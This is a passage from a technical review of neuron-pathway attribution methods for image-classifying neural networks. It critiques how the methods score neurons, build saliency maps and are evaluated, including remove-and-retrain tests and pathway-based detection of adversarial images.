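But removing b raises y from 1 to 2, so by Khakzar and colleagues' definition b's marginal contribution is 1, as large as a's. Both scores miss this contribution because v is off at x = 1 and stays off while a and b shrink together, so using 5,000 steps instead of 50 would make no difference.

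Khakzar and colleagues describe NeuronIntGrad as an approximation to the Shapley value because it equals the *Aumann–Shapley value*, which extends the Shapley value to continuous quantities. But this extension in effect divides every neuron into tiny portions and adds the portions of all neurons at the same rate. It therefore leaves out the case where a is fully present and b is absent, which makes the Shapley values 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0.

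So a neuron that matters because it keeps another neuron silent can be left out of the pathway, but only if it silences that neuron completely. Suppose the connection from b to v has a weight of −k instead of −2. As long as k is below 1, v is partly on, and b gets a NeuronMCT score of k. The score rises towards 1 as the inhibition gets stronger, then drops to 0 when k passes 1 and v goes off.

If we want to know which neurons carried the response to the output, a and u are the right answer, but an explanation of why the network gave this response and not another should include b.

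There is some evidence that the straight line also causes trouble in real networks. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found that integrated gradients on pixels did no better than random at ranking the pixels that matter to Swin-T, a transformer image classifier. They suggest two possible causes. One is a long stretch of the line on which the gradient hardly changes. The other, which also applies to the running example, is that the inputs' effects can cancel along the line. For the function (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the effects cancel at every point on the line, so both inputs get a score of zero. Adding noise to the points on the line, so that the inputs no longer move in step, largely restored the performance. In the running example, the same remedy would give b a negative score, because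 a would sometimes be more than twice b.

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, describe another kind of neuron that rankings can miss. They look for neurons that hold the most information about how a network arrives at a class, then group images of that class by those neurons' activity. In Inception-v3, an image classifier, they found a neuron that isn't among the most active for "goldfish" but is on for one group of goldfish pictures and off for another. One group mostly shows single fish and the other shoals. They argue that attribution methods would normally overlook such a neuron because its average activation over the class is low.

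This applies less to Khakzar and colleagues' method than it seems to, because the method ranks neurons separately for each image. The goldfish neuron could well score highly on images that activate it. On other images it is dead and scores zero, even if its inactivity distinguishes them from the images that activate it.

Both scores multiply by aⱼ, so every dead neuron scores zero and cannot enter the pathway if the threshold is above zero. This design is sensible, but comparing methods by the share of dead neurons in their pathways provides no independent evidence for the contribution scores. Pathways selected by these scores contain 0% dead neurons by definition, as would pathways made of randomly chosen active neurons.

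### The pathway gradient

Khakzar and colleagues find which parts of the image a pathway responds to by turning the pathway into a *saliency map*, a picture that shows how much each pixel matters. Their method, the *pathway gradient*, has three steps.

1. Select a pathway with NeuronMCT or NeuronIntGrad.
2. Replace every neuron outside the pathway with a constant equal to its activation on this image.
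3. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.

The neurons outside the pathway are therefore frozen rather than set to zero, as they would be in pruning. Freezing any neurons leaves the output the same, so it would be useless for pruning. But it does change the gradient, because a frozen neuron is constant and doesn't pass on changes in the pixels.

In a ReLU network, the ordinary gradient for a pixel is the sum, over all active paths that start there, of the product of the weights along each path. Freezing a neuron removes every path through it from the sum, leaving only the paths that lie entirely inside the pathway. There may be billions of these, but one backward pass computes their sum without listing them. If the pathway contains every active neuron, the result is the ordinary gradient.

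Dropping paths can reveal effects of an input that cancel out in the full gradient. In the two-input example from Lim and colleagues, one path contributes −x₁ + x₂ and another contributes −x₁ − x₂ + 4. The ordinary gradient is (−2, 0), so x₂ seems not to matter. If we keep the first path and freeze a neuron that is only on the second, the gradient becomes (−1, 1), and x₂ seems to raise the output. If we keep the second path instead, the gradient is (−1, −1) and x₂ seems to lower the output, so the quality of the map depends on how well the paths are selected.

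### What local linearity adds

Khakzar and colleagues justify the map by proving that the pathway is *locally linear*, meaning that in some region around the image, the output is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The gradient is the same everywhere in that region, so it describes how the output changes throughout the region, not only at the image itself.

The proof starts from the sum zⱼ that enters neuron j's ReLU. As long as no z crosses zero, the same neurons stay on and the network stays linear. In that region zⱼ is itself linear in the pixels, so the shortest distance at which neuron j can switch is |zⱼ| divided by ‖∇ₓzⱼ‖, the fastest rate at which zⱼ can change. The radius of the largest ball around the image in which nothing switches is the smallest of these distances:

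r = minⱼ |zⱼ| / ‖∇ₓzⱼ‖

Neurons with a zero gradient don't count, because they can't be the first to switch. The formula comes from *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019).

If the neurons outside the pathway are frozen at constant values, they can't switch, so the minimum covers only the neurons in the pathway. Each of those has a nonzero contribution, so its activation is nonzero and its z must be positive. All the distances are therefore positive, and so is the smallest, which proves that r > 0.

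But the same argument works for the full network. It requires every z to be nonzero, so z = −2 works as well as z = 2. Only an image that lands exactly on a switching point has no linear region around it, and that practically never happens. So Khakzar and colleagues' claim on their poster that the original network "is not locally linear" is wrong by the definition they use in the proof.

They also say that pathways selected by pruning would not be guaranteed to be linear, because they contain dead neurons, and that it would be "senseless" to use them for saliency maps. The argument about linearity fails for the same reason as before. A dead neuron is normally some distance from switching on, so a pathway that contains one also has a linear region.

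Perhaps the claim is really about size. A full network might have a linear region so small that changing one pixel by one shade of grey leaves it, while the pathway has a useful one. Freezing does take neurons out of the minimum, which tends to make r larger. But it also changes the gradients of the neurons that remain, and this can make r smaller. Take

a = ReLU(x + 9), b = ReLU(x + 9), d = ReLU(a − b + 1), y = d

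At x = 1, a and b are both 10 and d is 1. In the full network, a and b cancel, and no neuron switches until x falls to −9, so r = 10. The signed NeuronIntGrad scores are 10 for a, −10 for b and 1 for d. If we keep the top two, a and d, and freeze b at 10, d becomes ReLU(x), which switches off at x = 0, so r = 1. Selecting a pathway has made the linear region ten times smaller here.

The map is misleading here as well. The full network outputs 1 for every x, but the pathway gradient is 1, which wrongly suggests that the output rises with x. Although x does influence d through a, b cancels that influence, so b is part of the explanation.

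Khakzar and colleagues don't report the size of the region for either the pathways or the full networks, though it can be measured. Other work suggests that it is small for full networks. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that in simple networks with one hidden layer, the linear regions after normal training are too small to guarantee anything useful about nearby inputs. Lee and colleagues measured how far the regions extend around handwritten digits in a four-layer network. They could enlarge the regions with a special kind of training, but accuracy fell as the regions grew. Neither paper looks at pathways with frozen neurons, so these could still have much larger regions. For now, any practical reason to prefer the gradient of a pathway to the gradient of the whole network has to come from experiments rather than from the proof.

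### Three tests of the maps

The first test checks whether the map depends on what the network has learned. Khakzar and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. After each layer, they compared the new saliency maps for 1,000 ImageNet images with the originals. A map that stays the same can't be explaining the network, since the random weights have erased what it learned. *Guided backpropagation* fails this test. It alters the gradient during the backward pass and produces attractive maps that are close to a copy of the image. The pathway gradient passes because its maps changed, but a method can pass and still pick out the wrong pixels.

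The second test removed pixels from the image, from least to most important, and measured how much the output changed. If the map correctly identifies the unimportant pixels, the output should barely change at first.

The third test is *remove-and-retrain*, or ROAR. It removes the pixels rated most important from every image in the dataset, then trains a new network on the damaged images. If the new network is still accurate, the removed pixels can't have been essential. Retraining addresses a weakness of the second test, which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out when they introduced ROAR in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A network may fail on an image full of holes because it has never seen holes, and not because the image has lost anything important. Khakzar and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained each network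 three times. This required 105 training sessions, so they left out ImageNet and used two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds).

The table gives the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better in every column. The "input" methods apply the same two scores directly to pixels. *Grad-CAM*, a popular method, combines the channels of the last convolutional layer into a coarse map and stretches it to the size of the image.

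| Method | Retrain, CIFAR-10 | Retrain, Birdsnap | Least relevant first, CIFAR-10 | Least relevant first, Birdsnap | Least relevant first, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.046 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.702 | 0.243 | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.044 |
| Input × gradient | 0.723 | 0.242 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| Input integrated gradients | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
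| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

The pathway maps are far better than the input methods in every column. Khakzar and colleagues think this is because pixels are correlated. Removing one pixel from a picture of a dog barely changes how much it looks like a dog, whatever other pixels are present, so even an exact Shapley value for that pixel would be close to zero. A hidden neuron responds to a whole group of related pixels, so removing it has a real effect.

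This is plausible, but the comparison changes two things at once. The input method shows contributions, whereas the pathway method uses contributions only to select neurons and then shows a gradient. The ordinary gradient is a better control, because it equals the pathway gradient when every active neuron is in the pathway. Compared with this control, selecting neurons improves the retraining result on CIFAR-10 from 0.728 to 0.574.

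NeuronIntGrad and Grad-CAM perform similarly. NeuronIntGrad is ahead by 0.010 on CIFAR-10, while Grad-CAM is ahead by 0.003 on Birdsnap and slightly ahead on ImageNet. The pathway maps have finer detail than Grad-CAM's. The smoothed version, which Khakzar and colleagues made by filtering isolated specks out of the pathway map, performs best overall.

### From a good map to a critical pathway

Khakzar and colleagues conclude that these experiments also confirm the pathways. That conclusion requires a further inference, because the tests use the pathway only to produce the map. The researchers removed the pixels from the input of the intact original network and, in the third test, from the input of a newly trained one. They never removed the pathway, or everything outside it, to see how the output changed.

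A good map is weak evidence for a good pathway. A set of irrelevant neurons would be unlikely to highlight the right pixels, but Grad-CAM does about as well without selecting a pathway, so a map can score highly for other reasons. Very different pathways can also produce similar maps, because many neurons respond to the same part of an image. If a pathway contained half the neurons that detect a bird's head, replacing them with the other half might hardly change the map.

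Two comparisons would have made the evidence stronger. One is the pathway gradient for the same number of active neurons, chosen either at random or by highest activation. This would show whether the contribution scores matter or whether using fewer paths helps regardless of how they are chosen. The other is the pathway gradient for pruned pathways, which Khakzar and colleagues ruled out in advance. If the maps from Distillation Guided Routing had been much worse, this would have directly supported choosing neurons by contribution.

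### How far to trust remove-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues pointed out two limits of their procedure. The network they test has the same architecture as the one the map explains, but it is a different, retrained network. Also, if the same information is present in two places, the new network can learn to use the second after the first is removed, so accuracy stays high even though the original network relied on the first. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) goes further, arguing that retraining, unlike removal without retraining, measures which pixels are informative in the data.

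Later work found that the results also depend on the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the hole is on the left when the object was on the left. The new network can read the answer from the position of the hole, its accuracy stays high, and the good map gets a bad result. In terms of *mutual information* I, the amount that one thing reveals about another,

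I(image; class) = I(image; class | mask) + I(mask; class) − I(mask; class | image)

where "image" means the image after removal and "mask" means the pattern of removed pixels. The test is supposed to measure the first term on the right. The second is what the mask gives away by itself. If one can see exactly where the holes are, because they all have the same colour, the third term is zero and nothing offsets the leak. Rong and colleagues fill the holes with noisy values that blend in with the surroundings. They report that this makes the rankings more consistent, and that one can then skip the retraining and save 99% of the computation.

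Blurring a map usually improves its result on this test, a separate problem that bears directly on the 0.524 for the smoothed maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which lists Khakzar and colleagues among the test's users. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about how the network works. The study covered two kinds of blurring on nine kinds of map, with three datasets and three amounts of removal. Of the 81 comparisons for each kind of blurring, one kind improved the result in 74 and the other in 76. With Rong and colleagues' correction, which fills in the holes, the figures were 76 and 78, so the correction doesn't solve this problem.

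This seems to be because a solid hole destroys more than scattered dots do. Song and colleagues removed pixels from bird photographs completely at random, either as single dots or as one rectangle, and retrained.

| Share removed | Accuracy, random dots | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

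Neither mask contains any information about the network, yet at 50% they differ by more than 40 points. Across the unblurred maps, the smoothness of the mask alone predicted most of the differences in accuracy, with R² between 0.82 and 0.95.

So the improvement from 0.574 to 0.524 is no reason to think the smoothed maps are more faithful. That improvement is five times the lead over Grad-CAM on the same dataset. Khakzar and colleagues noted that smooth maps seem to do well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same for another method, which matched Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 after smoothing. In Khakzar and colleagues' table, smoothing also improves the result for least relevant pixels, so that test may have a similar bias.

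The 0.741 for input integrated gradients is also doubtful because Cai and colleagues found that the test can be unfair to methods with signed scores. A pixel gets a negative score if it is evidence for another class, and such pixels often belong to the object itself. The test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the negative ones stay in place and the new network learns from them. When Cai and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, integrated gradients went from worse than random to the best of the three methods they compared, on all three of their smaller datasets, which included CIFAR-10. They didn't test pathway gradients, which are also signed and may have the same problem, so it's hard to say how much of the gap between 0.741 and 0.574 would remain without it.

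*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still calls remove-and-retrain one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it accounts for how unfamiliar damaged images look to the network. It recommends comparing every result with random removal, but Khakzar and colleagues' tables don't include that comparison. Given Song and colleagues' experiment, removing random dots would be too easy a comparison anyway. A fair one would use random masks as smooth as the map being tested.

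## Tracing backward from the output, and comparing inputs

Khakzar and colleagues rank all the neurons in a network in a single list, ignoring which neurons feed which. One can also build a pathway step by step, starting at the output and finding which inputs supplied each neuron's value. Qiu, Leng and colleagues do this in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) and call the result the *effective path*, although it is a pathway because it normally contains many paths. The idea comes from software engineering, where a compiler can record which sequences of instructions a program runs.

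### The effective path

The method has one setting, θ, which is the share of each neuron's value that the pathway has to account for.

1. Start with the output neuron of the predicted class.
2. Multiply each activation that feeds this neuron by the weight of its connection.
3. Keep the fewest connections whose products add up to at least θ times the neuron's value.
4. Add the neurons at the other end of those connections to the pathway, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of them, back to the pixels.

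For neuron j, step 3 solves

min |K| with Σₖ∈K aₖ wₖⱼ ≥ θ zⱼ

where zⱼ is the sum that enters j's ReLU and K is the set of connections kept. This is easy to solve exactly: sort the products and take them from the top until they reach the threshold. Suppose a neuron has a value of 10 and five inputs.

| Input | Activation | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
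| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | −4 |

At θ = 0.5 the products must reach 5, so input 1 is enough. At θ = 0.9 they must reach 9, which takes inputs 1 and 2. These two are also enough at θ = 1, because their products add up to 10. Input 3 has the highest activation but is left out because its weight is small. Input 5 is left out at every θ because its product is negative and can't help reach the threshold.

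The effective path therefore includes only excitatory contributions. In the running example, where v = ReLU(a − 2b) and y = u + v, the method finds x → a → u → y at any θ. It can't select the dead neuron v, whose product is zero, so it avoids the main problem with pruning. But it also can't select b, even when v is still partly active and gradient times activation would include b.

In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, so the method chooses only among the connections from that patch. Many connections in the layer share one weight, so Qiu and colleagues count connections, which they call synapses, separately from weights. Where a layer passes on only the largest of several inputs, the method keeps that input.

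The guarantee weakens with depth. The connections kept in the last layer supply at least a share θ of the output, those kept in the layer before supply at least θ of each kept neuron's value, and so on. With L layers of connections, the pathway is guaranteed to carry only θᴸ of the output. AlexNet has eight such layers, so at θ = 0.5 the guaranteed share is 0.4%. The real share is probably much higher, because the last connection added usually overshoots the threshold, but Qiu and colleagues don't report it.

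The method is much faster than learning a gate for every channel. Tracing the effective path of one image took 1.4 seconds on AlexNet and 68 seconds on ResNet-50, compared with 106 and 406 seconds for Distillation Guided Routing.

### Relevance and the critical decision path

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, choose neurons by *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This technique takes the output score of the predicted class and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their products. In the form given by Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, the rule is

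Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢ wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ wₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

where j runs over the neurons that i feeds and k over all the inputs of j. If the neuron in the table above has a relevance of 10, its inputs receive 6, 4, 3, 1 and −4. If it has a relevance of 5, they receive half as much. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the relevances in every layer add up to the output score.

In a ReLU network without biases, this rule gives a familiar result. The denominator is then simply aⱼ for every active neuron, and working back from the output gives Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ. Relevance is therefore the same as gradient times activation. (Biases change this, as do variants of the rule that keep the denominator away from zero.)

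Xie and colleagues change how neurons are selected. In each layer, they take the neurons with the highest positive relevance until the sum of their relevance exceeds a share α of the output score. The selected neurons form the *critical decision path*. Because every layer has its own quota, a narrow layer can't crowd out a wide one, as it can when neurons from the whole network are ranked in a single list.

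To find out whether these neurons matter, they set the neurons to zero and counted how often the predicted class changed. They then did the same with all the other neurons. The table gives the results on the training images at the α they chose for each network.

| Network and images | α | Average share of a layer kept | Class changes without the pathway | Class changes with only the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
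| Five-layer network, handwritten digits | 0.8 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| Twelve-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 0.7 | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

The fourth column has the same weakness as the removal test by Wang and colleagues, since there is no random control.

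The last column is better evidence because dead neurons have no relevance, so they are held at zero and can't become active. In four of the five networks, the originally active neurons on the pathway are enough to preserve the class on about 98% of images or more. The exception is VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs, where the pathway is twice as wide but fails to preserve the class on one image in eight.

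Xie and colleagues also divided each layer of the pathway into fifths by relevance and zeroed one fifth at a time. On the digits, zeroing the top fifth changed 99% of predictions and zeroing the bottom fifth changed 49%. On the twelve-layer network, zeroing the whole pathway changed every prediction, but zeroing the top fifth changed only 9%, and zeroing any other fifth changed no more than that. The parts of that pathway can evidently compensate for one another, so a neuron can have high relevance even when removing it would not change the prediction.

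### A strong path that both methods miss

Both methods decide layer by layer, and a path that is strong as a whole can fail at a single step. Take a network with nine inputs, all equal to 1:

p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈), q = ReLU(2x₉), y = p + q

Then p = 8, q = 2 and y = 10. Of the nine paths, the eight through p are worth 1 each and the one through q is worth 2, so the strongest path is x₉ → q → y.

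The effective path at θ = 0.5 must first account for at least 5 of the 10. The neuron p alone supplies 8, so q is dropped, along with the strongest path, which runs through it. The next step must account for 4 of p's 8, and any four of p's inputs are enough. This leaves four paths worth 1 each. The method chooses p over q because p's many weak paths add up to a larger total.

Selecting neurons by relevance works no better. At α = 0.7, the selected hidden neurons need a total relevance above 7, so p alone is enough. In the input layer, the method selects x₉ first because it has the highest relevance, then six of the other inputs. But x₉ connects only to q, which the method left out, so the pathway includes an input with no connection to the rest of it. This happens because the method fills each layer's quota without checking where a neuron's relevance came from. The effective path can't have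 this problem because it adds only neurons that feed one it has already kept.

Raising θ or α to 0.9 brings q back in this example, but it also makes the pathway larger. For any setting below 1, there are still networks whose strongest path is left out. Only an exact search over whole paths is guaranteed to find the strongest ones.

Strongly negative paths are harder to recover. If x₉ fed q with a weight of 2 and q fed y with a weight of −1, the path would lower the output by 2. Its effect would still be twice as large as that of any other path, but neither method would select q at any setting.

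### Pathways for a whole class

An effective path either includes a connection or leaves it out, so one can merge the paths of many images by taking every connection that appears in at least one. Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of all the training images at θ = 0.5. The merged path contained the following share of each network's connections.

| Network | Connections in the merged pathway |
|---|---|
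| LeNet | 13.8% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| AlexNet | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.7% |

These figures cover the whole training set, so the pathway for a single image must be smaller. Qiu and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues kept 13.5% of VGG-16 for a single image. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 13.5% counts channels, and keeping 13.5% of the channels on both sides of a layer keeps only about 1.8% of the connections between them.

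Merging the pathways of correctly classified images from one class gives a pathway for that class. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between class pathways using the Jaccard similarity of their connections. In LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits, the overlap between two digits averages about 0.5. The digit 1 has the most distinctive pathway, with an average overlap of about 0.35, while 5 and 8 overlap most, at 0.60. For 15 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the overlap is 0.44 to 0.58 between classes from the same group, such as two kinds of flower, and 0.37 to 0.49 between classes from different groups.

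Qiu and colleagues call this *path specialization* and say that two digits have about half their paths in common, which understates the overlap. If two pathways of equal size have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, each shares two thirds of its connections with the other. Two random sets of connections of this size would have a similarity of at most 0.07, so the class pathways in LeNet are far more alike than they would be by chance. That makes sense if all digits depend on the same early features. The word "specialization" emphasizes the differences between the pathways, which are smaller than the overlap.

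We can attribute the remaining differences to the class only if we also know how much pathways differ within a class. Xie and colleagues compared the critical decision paths of single images in five networks. Depending on the network, the average similarity was 0.48 to 0.67 for two images of the same class and 0.23 to 0.39 for two images of different classes. The pathway therefore clearly depends on the class, although it still differs a good deal between images of the same class.

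A plain union also keeps growing with the number of images, and one odd image can add connections permanently. Xie and colleagues therefore sort the images of a class into clusters with similar pathways, and keep only the neurons that appear in more than a set share of a cluster's pathways. In the digit network, two clusters of the same digit have a similarity of 0.38, about the same as two different digits (0.39). They take this as a sign that the network has several ways of recognising a class. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because an algorithm that sorts pathways by similarity will produce dissimilar clusters even when the pathways vary smoothly.

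These shared pathways can be very small. In the twelve-layer network, with seven clusters per class, the neurons common to more than 90% of a cluster's pathways make up 5.4% of a layer on average. With only these neurons left on, the predicted class changed for 1.6% of the cluster's images. But Xie and colleagues tested each pathway only on the images it came from, so a network reduced to its "cat" neurons might predict "cat" for any image.

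Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested class pathways on other classes, using VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. For each of the ten classes, they scored every channel by its average activation on that class multiplied by the size of the gradient. They kept all the channels in the early layers, where features are common to all classes, and the top 10% in each of the last six convolutional layers. They set the output layer's biases to zero and didn't retrain the network.

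On average, the reduced networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class and 11.0% of the images of other classes. Given 1,000 images, 100 from each class, a reduced network would accept about 99 of the 100 images of its own class and 99 of the 900 others, so about half of the images it accepted would be from other classes. The pathway for "cat" carries most of the evidence for cats but lacks some of the evidence against them, which may come from channels that respond to other animals.

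More recent work changes the units or the kind of network. *NeurFlow* (2025) looks for groups of neurons and traces how the groups influence one another, which keeps the diagram small. Hatefi and colleagues (2026) use relevance in small language models to decide what to remove so that the circuit for a task remains. Removing something because its relevance is low is risky, as neuron b in the running example shows.

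### Detecting adversarial images

Researchers have used pathways to detect attacks, test networks and look for faulty neurons. A pathway can serve all three purposes if it varies informatively with the input, even if it doesn't explain the decision.

An *adversarial image* is one that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the network misclassifies it. If the network classifies an altered picture of a cat as a car wheel, the change might be detectable in the pathway. Wang and colleagues found that the gates of such an image resemble those of the original in the early layers and those of the false class in the later ones. They trained standard classifiers to tell adversarial images from unaltered ones by their gates.

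The usual measure of such a detector is the *AUC*, the area under a curve of hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With one training image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Wang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.879 to 0.905, depending on the classifier. With ten per class, they reached 0.904 to 0.915. An earlier detector that looked for inconsistent features had a reported AUC of 0.847.

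They tested only *targeted* attacks, in which the attacker chooses the false class, and they chose that class at random. An attacker who only wants the network to make a mistake usually ends up with a similar class, such as "tiger cat" for a tabby cat. In that case, the gates were hard or impossible to tell apart.

Qiu and colleagues compare the image's effective path with the pathway of the class the network predicts. The similarity is the share of the image's connections that also belong to the class pathway, measured separately in each layer. It is lower for adversarial images. They then trace a second effective path from the network's second choice. Here the adversarial images have the higher similarity, because the second choice is often the class the image belonged to before the attack. The detector combines the two:

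J = Σₗ ωₗ Jₗ − Σₗ ω′ₗ J′ₗ

where Jₗ is the similarity for the first choice in layer l, J′ₗ is the similarity for the second choice, and the weights ω and ω′ can't be negative. An image with a low J counts as adversarial.

For five untargeted attacks, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.95 on LeNet, 0.82 to 0.86 on AlexNet and 0.82 to 0.89 on ResNet-50. On AlexNet, it was 0.94 for a targeted attack and 0.80 to 0.90 for conspicuous patches pasted into the image. Larger patches were generally easier to detect. The effective-path detectors did better on most attacks than detectors that Qiu and colleagues built from the gates of Wang and colleagues and tested on the same images.

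The effective-path detector also did better on attacks missing from the training data. Qiu and colleagues added attacks to the training set one at a time and tested on every attack each time. The effective-path detector was already good on attacks it hadn't seen, while the simple gate-based detector improved abruptly on the targeted attacks once the training set included them.

Better pathways may not explain why the effective-path detector outperforms the gate-based one. The effective-path detector for AlexNet uses 16 numbers, two for each layer, while the gate-based detector learns from 1,152. A detector with fewer inputs is less likely to learn the peculiarities of one attack. A fairer comparison would reduce the gates to a similarity with each class as well.

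Two further results suggest that the exact pathway matters little to the detector. The AUC for one attack on AlexNet stayed between 0.86 and 0.87 as θ went from 0.5 to 1, although the pathway's size changed considerably. For every attack except random noise images, the last three layers of AlexNet gave as good a result as all eight, and on ResNet-50 the last ten of fifty layers were enough. The information the detector uses is already present near the output, so its success is no evidence that the method has traced the decision correctly from the pixels onwards.

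A detector that works shows that pathways carry information about the input, but a plain list of active neurons also carries such information. Neither paper compares the detector with the same formula applied to plain lists of the most active neurons, which would be necessary to show that tracing the pathway adds something.

A more pressing weakness of path-based detection as a defence is that both papers test only attackers who don't know about the detector. Qiu and colleagues mention MagNet, an earlier defence that other researchers defeated by making the alterations slightly larger. An attacker who knew about the effective path could search for an image that changes the class while keeping J high. The image's path would need to resemble a normal one only in the last few layers, where the detector gets nearly all its information. The results for tabby and tiger cats suggest an even simpler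 way to evade the gate-based detector, which is to choose a false class that resembles the true one.

### Measuring test coverage

Software engineers judge a set of tests partly by its *coverage*, for instance the share of a program's instructions that at least one test runs. The simplest counterpart for a neural network is the share of neurons that at least one test image activates. A few images can activate every neuron, so full coverage by this measure is too easy to reach.

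Xie and colleagues propose counting pathways instead. They compare each test image's critical decision path, layer by layer, with the shared pathway of every cluster in the predicted class. Each similarity falls between 0 and 1, a range they divide into 200 equal intervals. Coverage is the share of intervals that the test images reach, counted over all classes, clusters and layers. A set of tests scores highly if its pathways range from typical to very unusual.

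A useful measure should rise when a test set contains more images that the network gets wrong. Xie and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with misclassified or adversarial ones. Path coverage rose more steadily than the six older kinds of measure they compared it with, several of which sometimes fell.

They also report that path coverage rises when a test set's predictions are spread more evenly over the classes. The correlation was 0.61 for sets of 100 images and 0.87 for sets of 500. Much of this follows from the definition of coverage, because an image can only reach intervals that belong to its predicted class. If the network puts every test image in the same one of ten classes, coverage can't exceed a tenth. Coverage would therefore rise with more balanced predictions even if the pathways within each class were meaningless. The experiment with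 misclassified images is better evidence, because it keeps the number of tests fixed and changes only the kind of image.

### Looking for faulty neurons

Hashemifar and colleagues use relevance to look for the neurons responsible for a network's mistakes. They first select the critical neurons of each image, as Xie and colleagues do, with α = 0.7. Then they apply formulas that programmers use to find faulty lines of code. One of these, called Tarantula, gives each neuron the score

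S = f / (f + p)

where f is the share of failed tests in which the neuron was active and p is the share of passed tests in which it was active. A neuron that is active in 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes scores 0.8. The most suspicious neurons in each layer together form the suspicious pathway.

Nobody knows which neurons in an ordinary trained network are at fault, so Hashemifar and colleagues test the pathway indirectly. They alter images that the network classifies correctly, using gradient ascent to activate the suspicious neurons layer by layer while trying to keep the earlier layers active. If the pathway is faulty, the network should start making mistakes.

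They report a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, an older method that scores neurons without looking for pathways. The rate appears to be the share of misclassified images in which the suspicious neurons were active. It is not the share of faults found, or the share of altered images that the network gets wrong, since one digit network has a rate of 100% but still classifies 52% of the altered images correctly. The equivalent figure for all altered images averages 96.9% over the same networks and settings. The suspicious neurons were therefore active no more often in misclassified images than in altered images overall, and the high rate mainly shows that gradient ascent activated them.

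The drop in accuracy is more informative. With 50 suspicious neurons per layer and a formula other than Tarantula, the largest CIFAR-10 network correctly classified only 15% of the images altered by Hashemifar and colleagues' method, compared with over 99% of those altered by DeepFault. But on the digits, where Hashemifar and colleagues measured the distance from the original, their images were 1.4 to 2 times as far away as DeepFault's. A network is likely to make more mistakes on images that have changed more, whichever neurons the changes activate.

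Two controls would help distinguish these explanations. One is to activate randomly chosen neurons with alterations of the same size. The other is to damage a few known neurons in a working network and see whether the method finds them, which would replace the indirect test with a direct one.

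## Scoring individual paths

An exact search over whole paths would find x₉ → q → y in the nine-input example, but it needs a way to score paths and find the highest-scoring ones without computing billions of scores.

### The contribution of one path

The simplest score is a path's term in the sum over active paths, but this leaves the biases over as separate terms. Liu and colleagues start instead from integrated gradients, which account for the whole output difference:

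F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

By the chain rule, the derivative for a pixel is a sum over all the paths that start there. With two hidden layers it is

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼₖ ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ × ∂aₖ/∂aⱼ × ∂y/∂aₖ

If we put this into the first formula and move the sum outside the integral, each term belongs to one path. That term is the path's contribution:

C(i, j, k) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ × ∂aₖ/∂aⱼ × ∂y/∂aₖ dα

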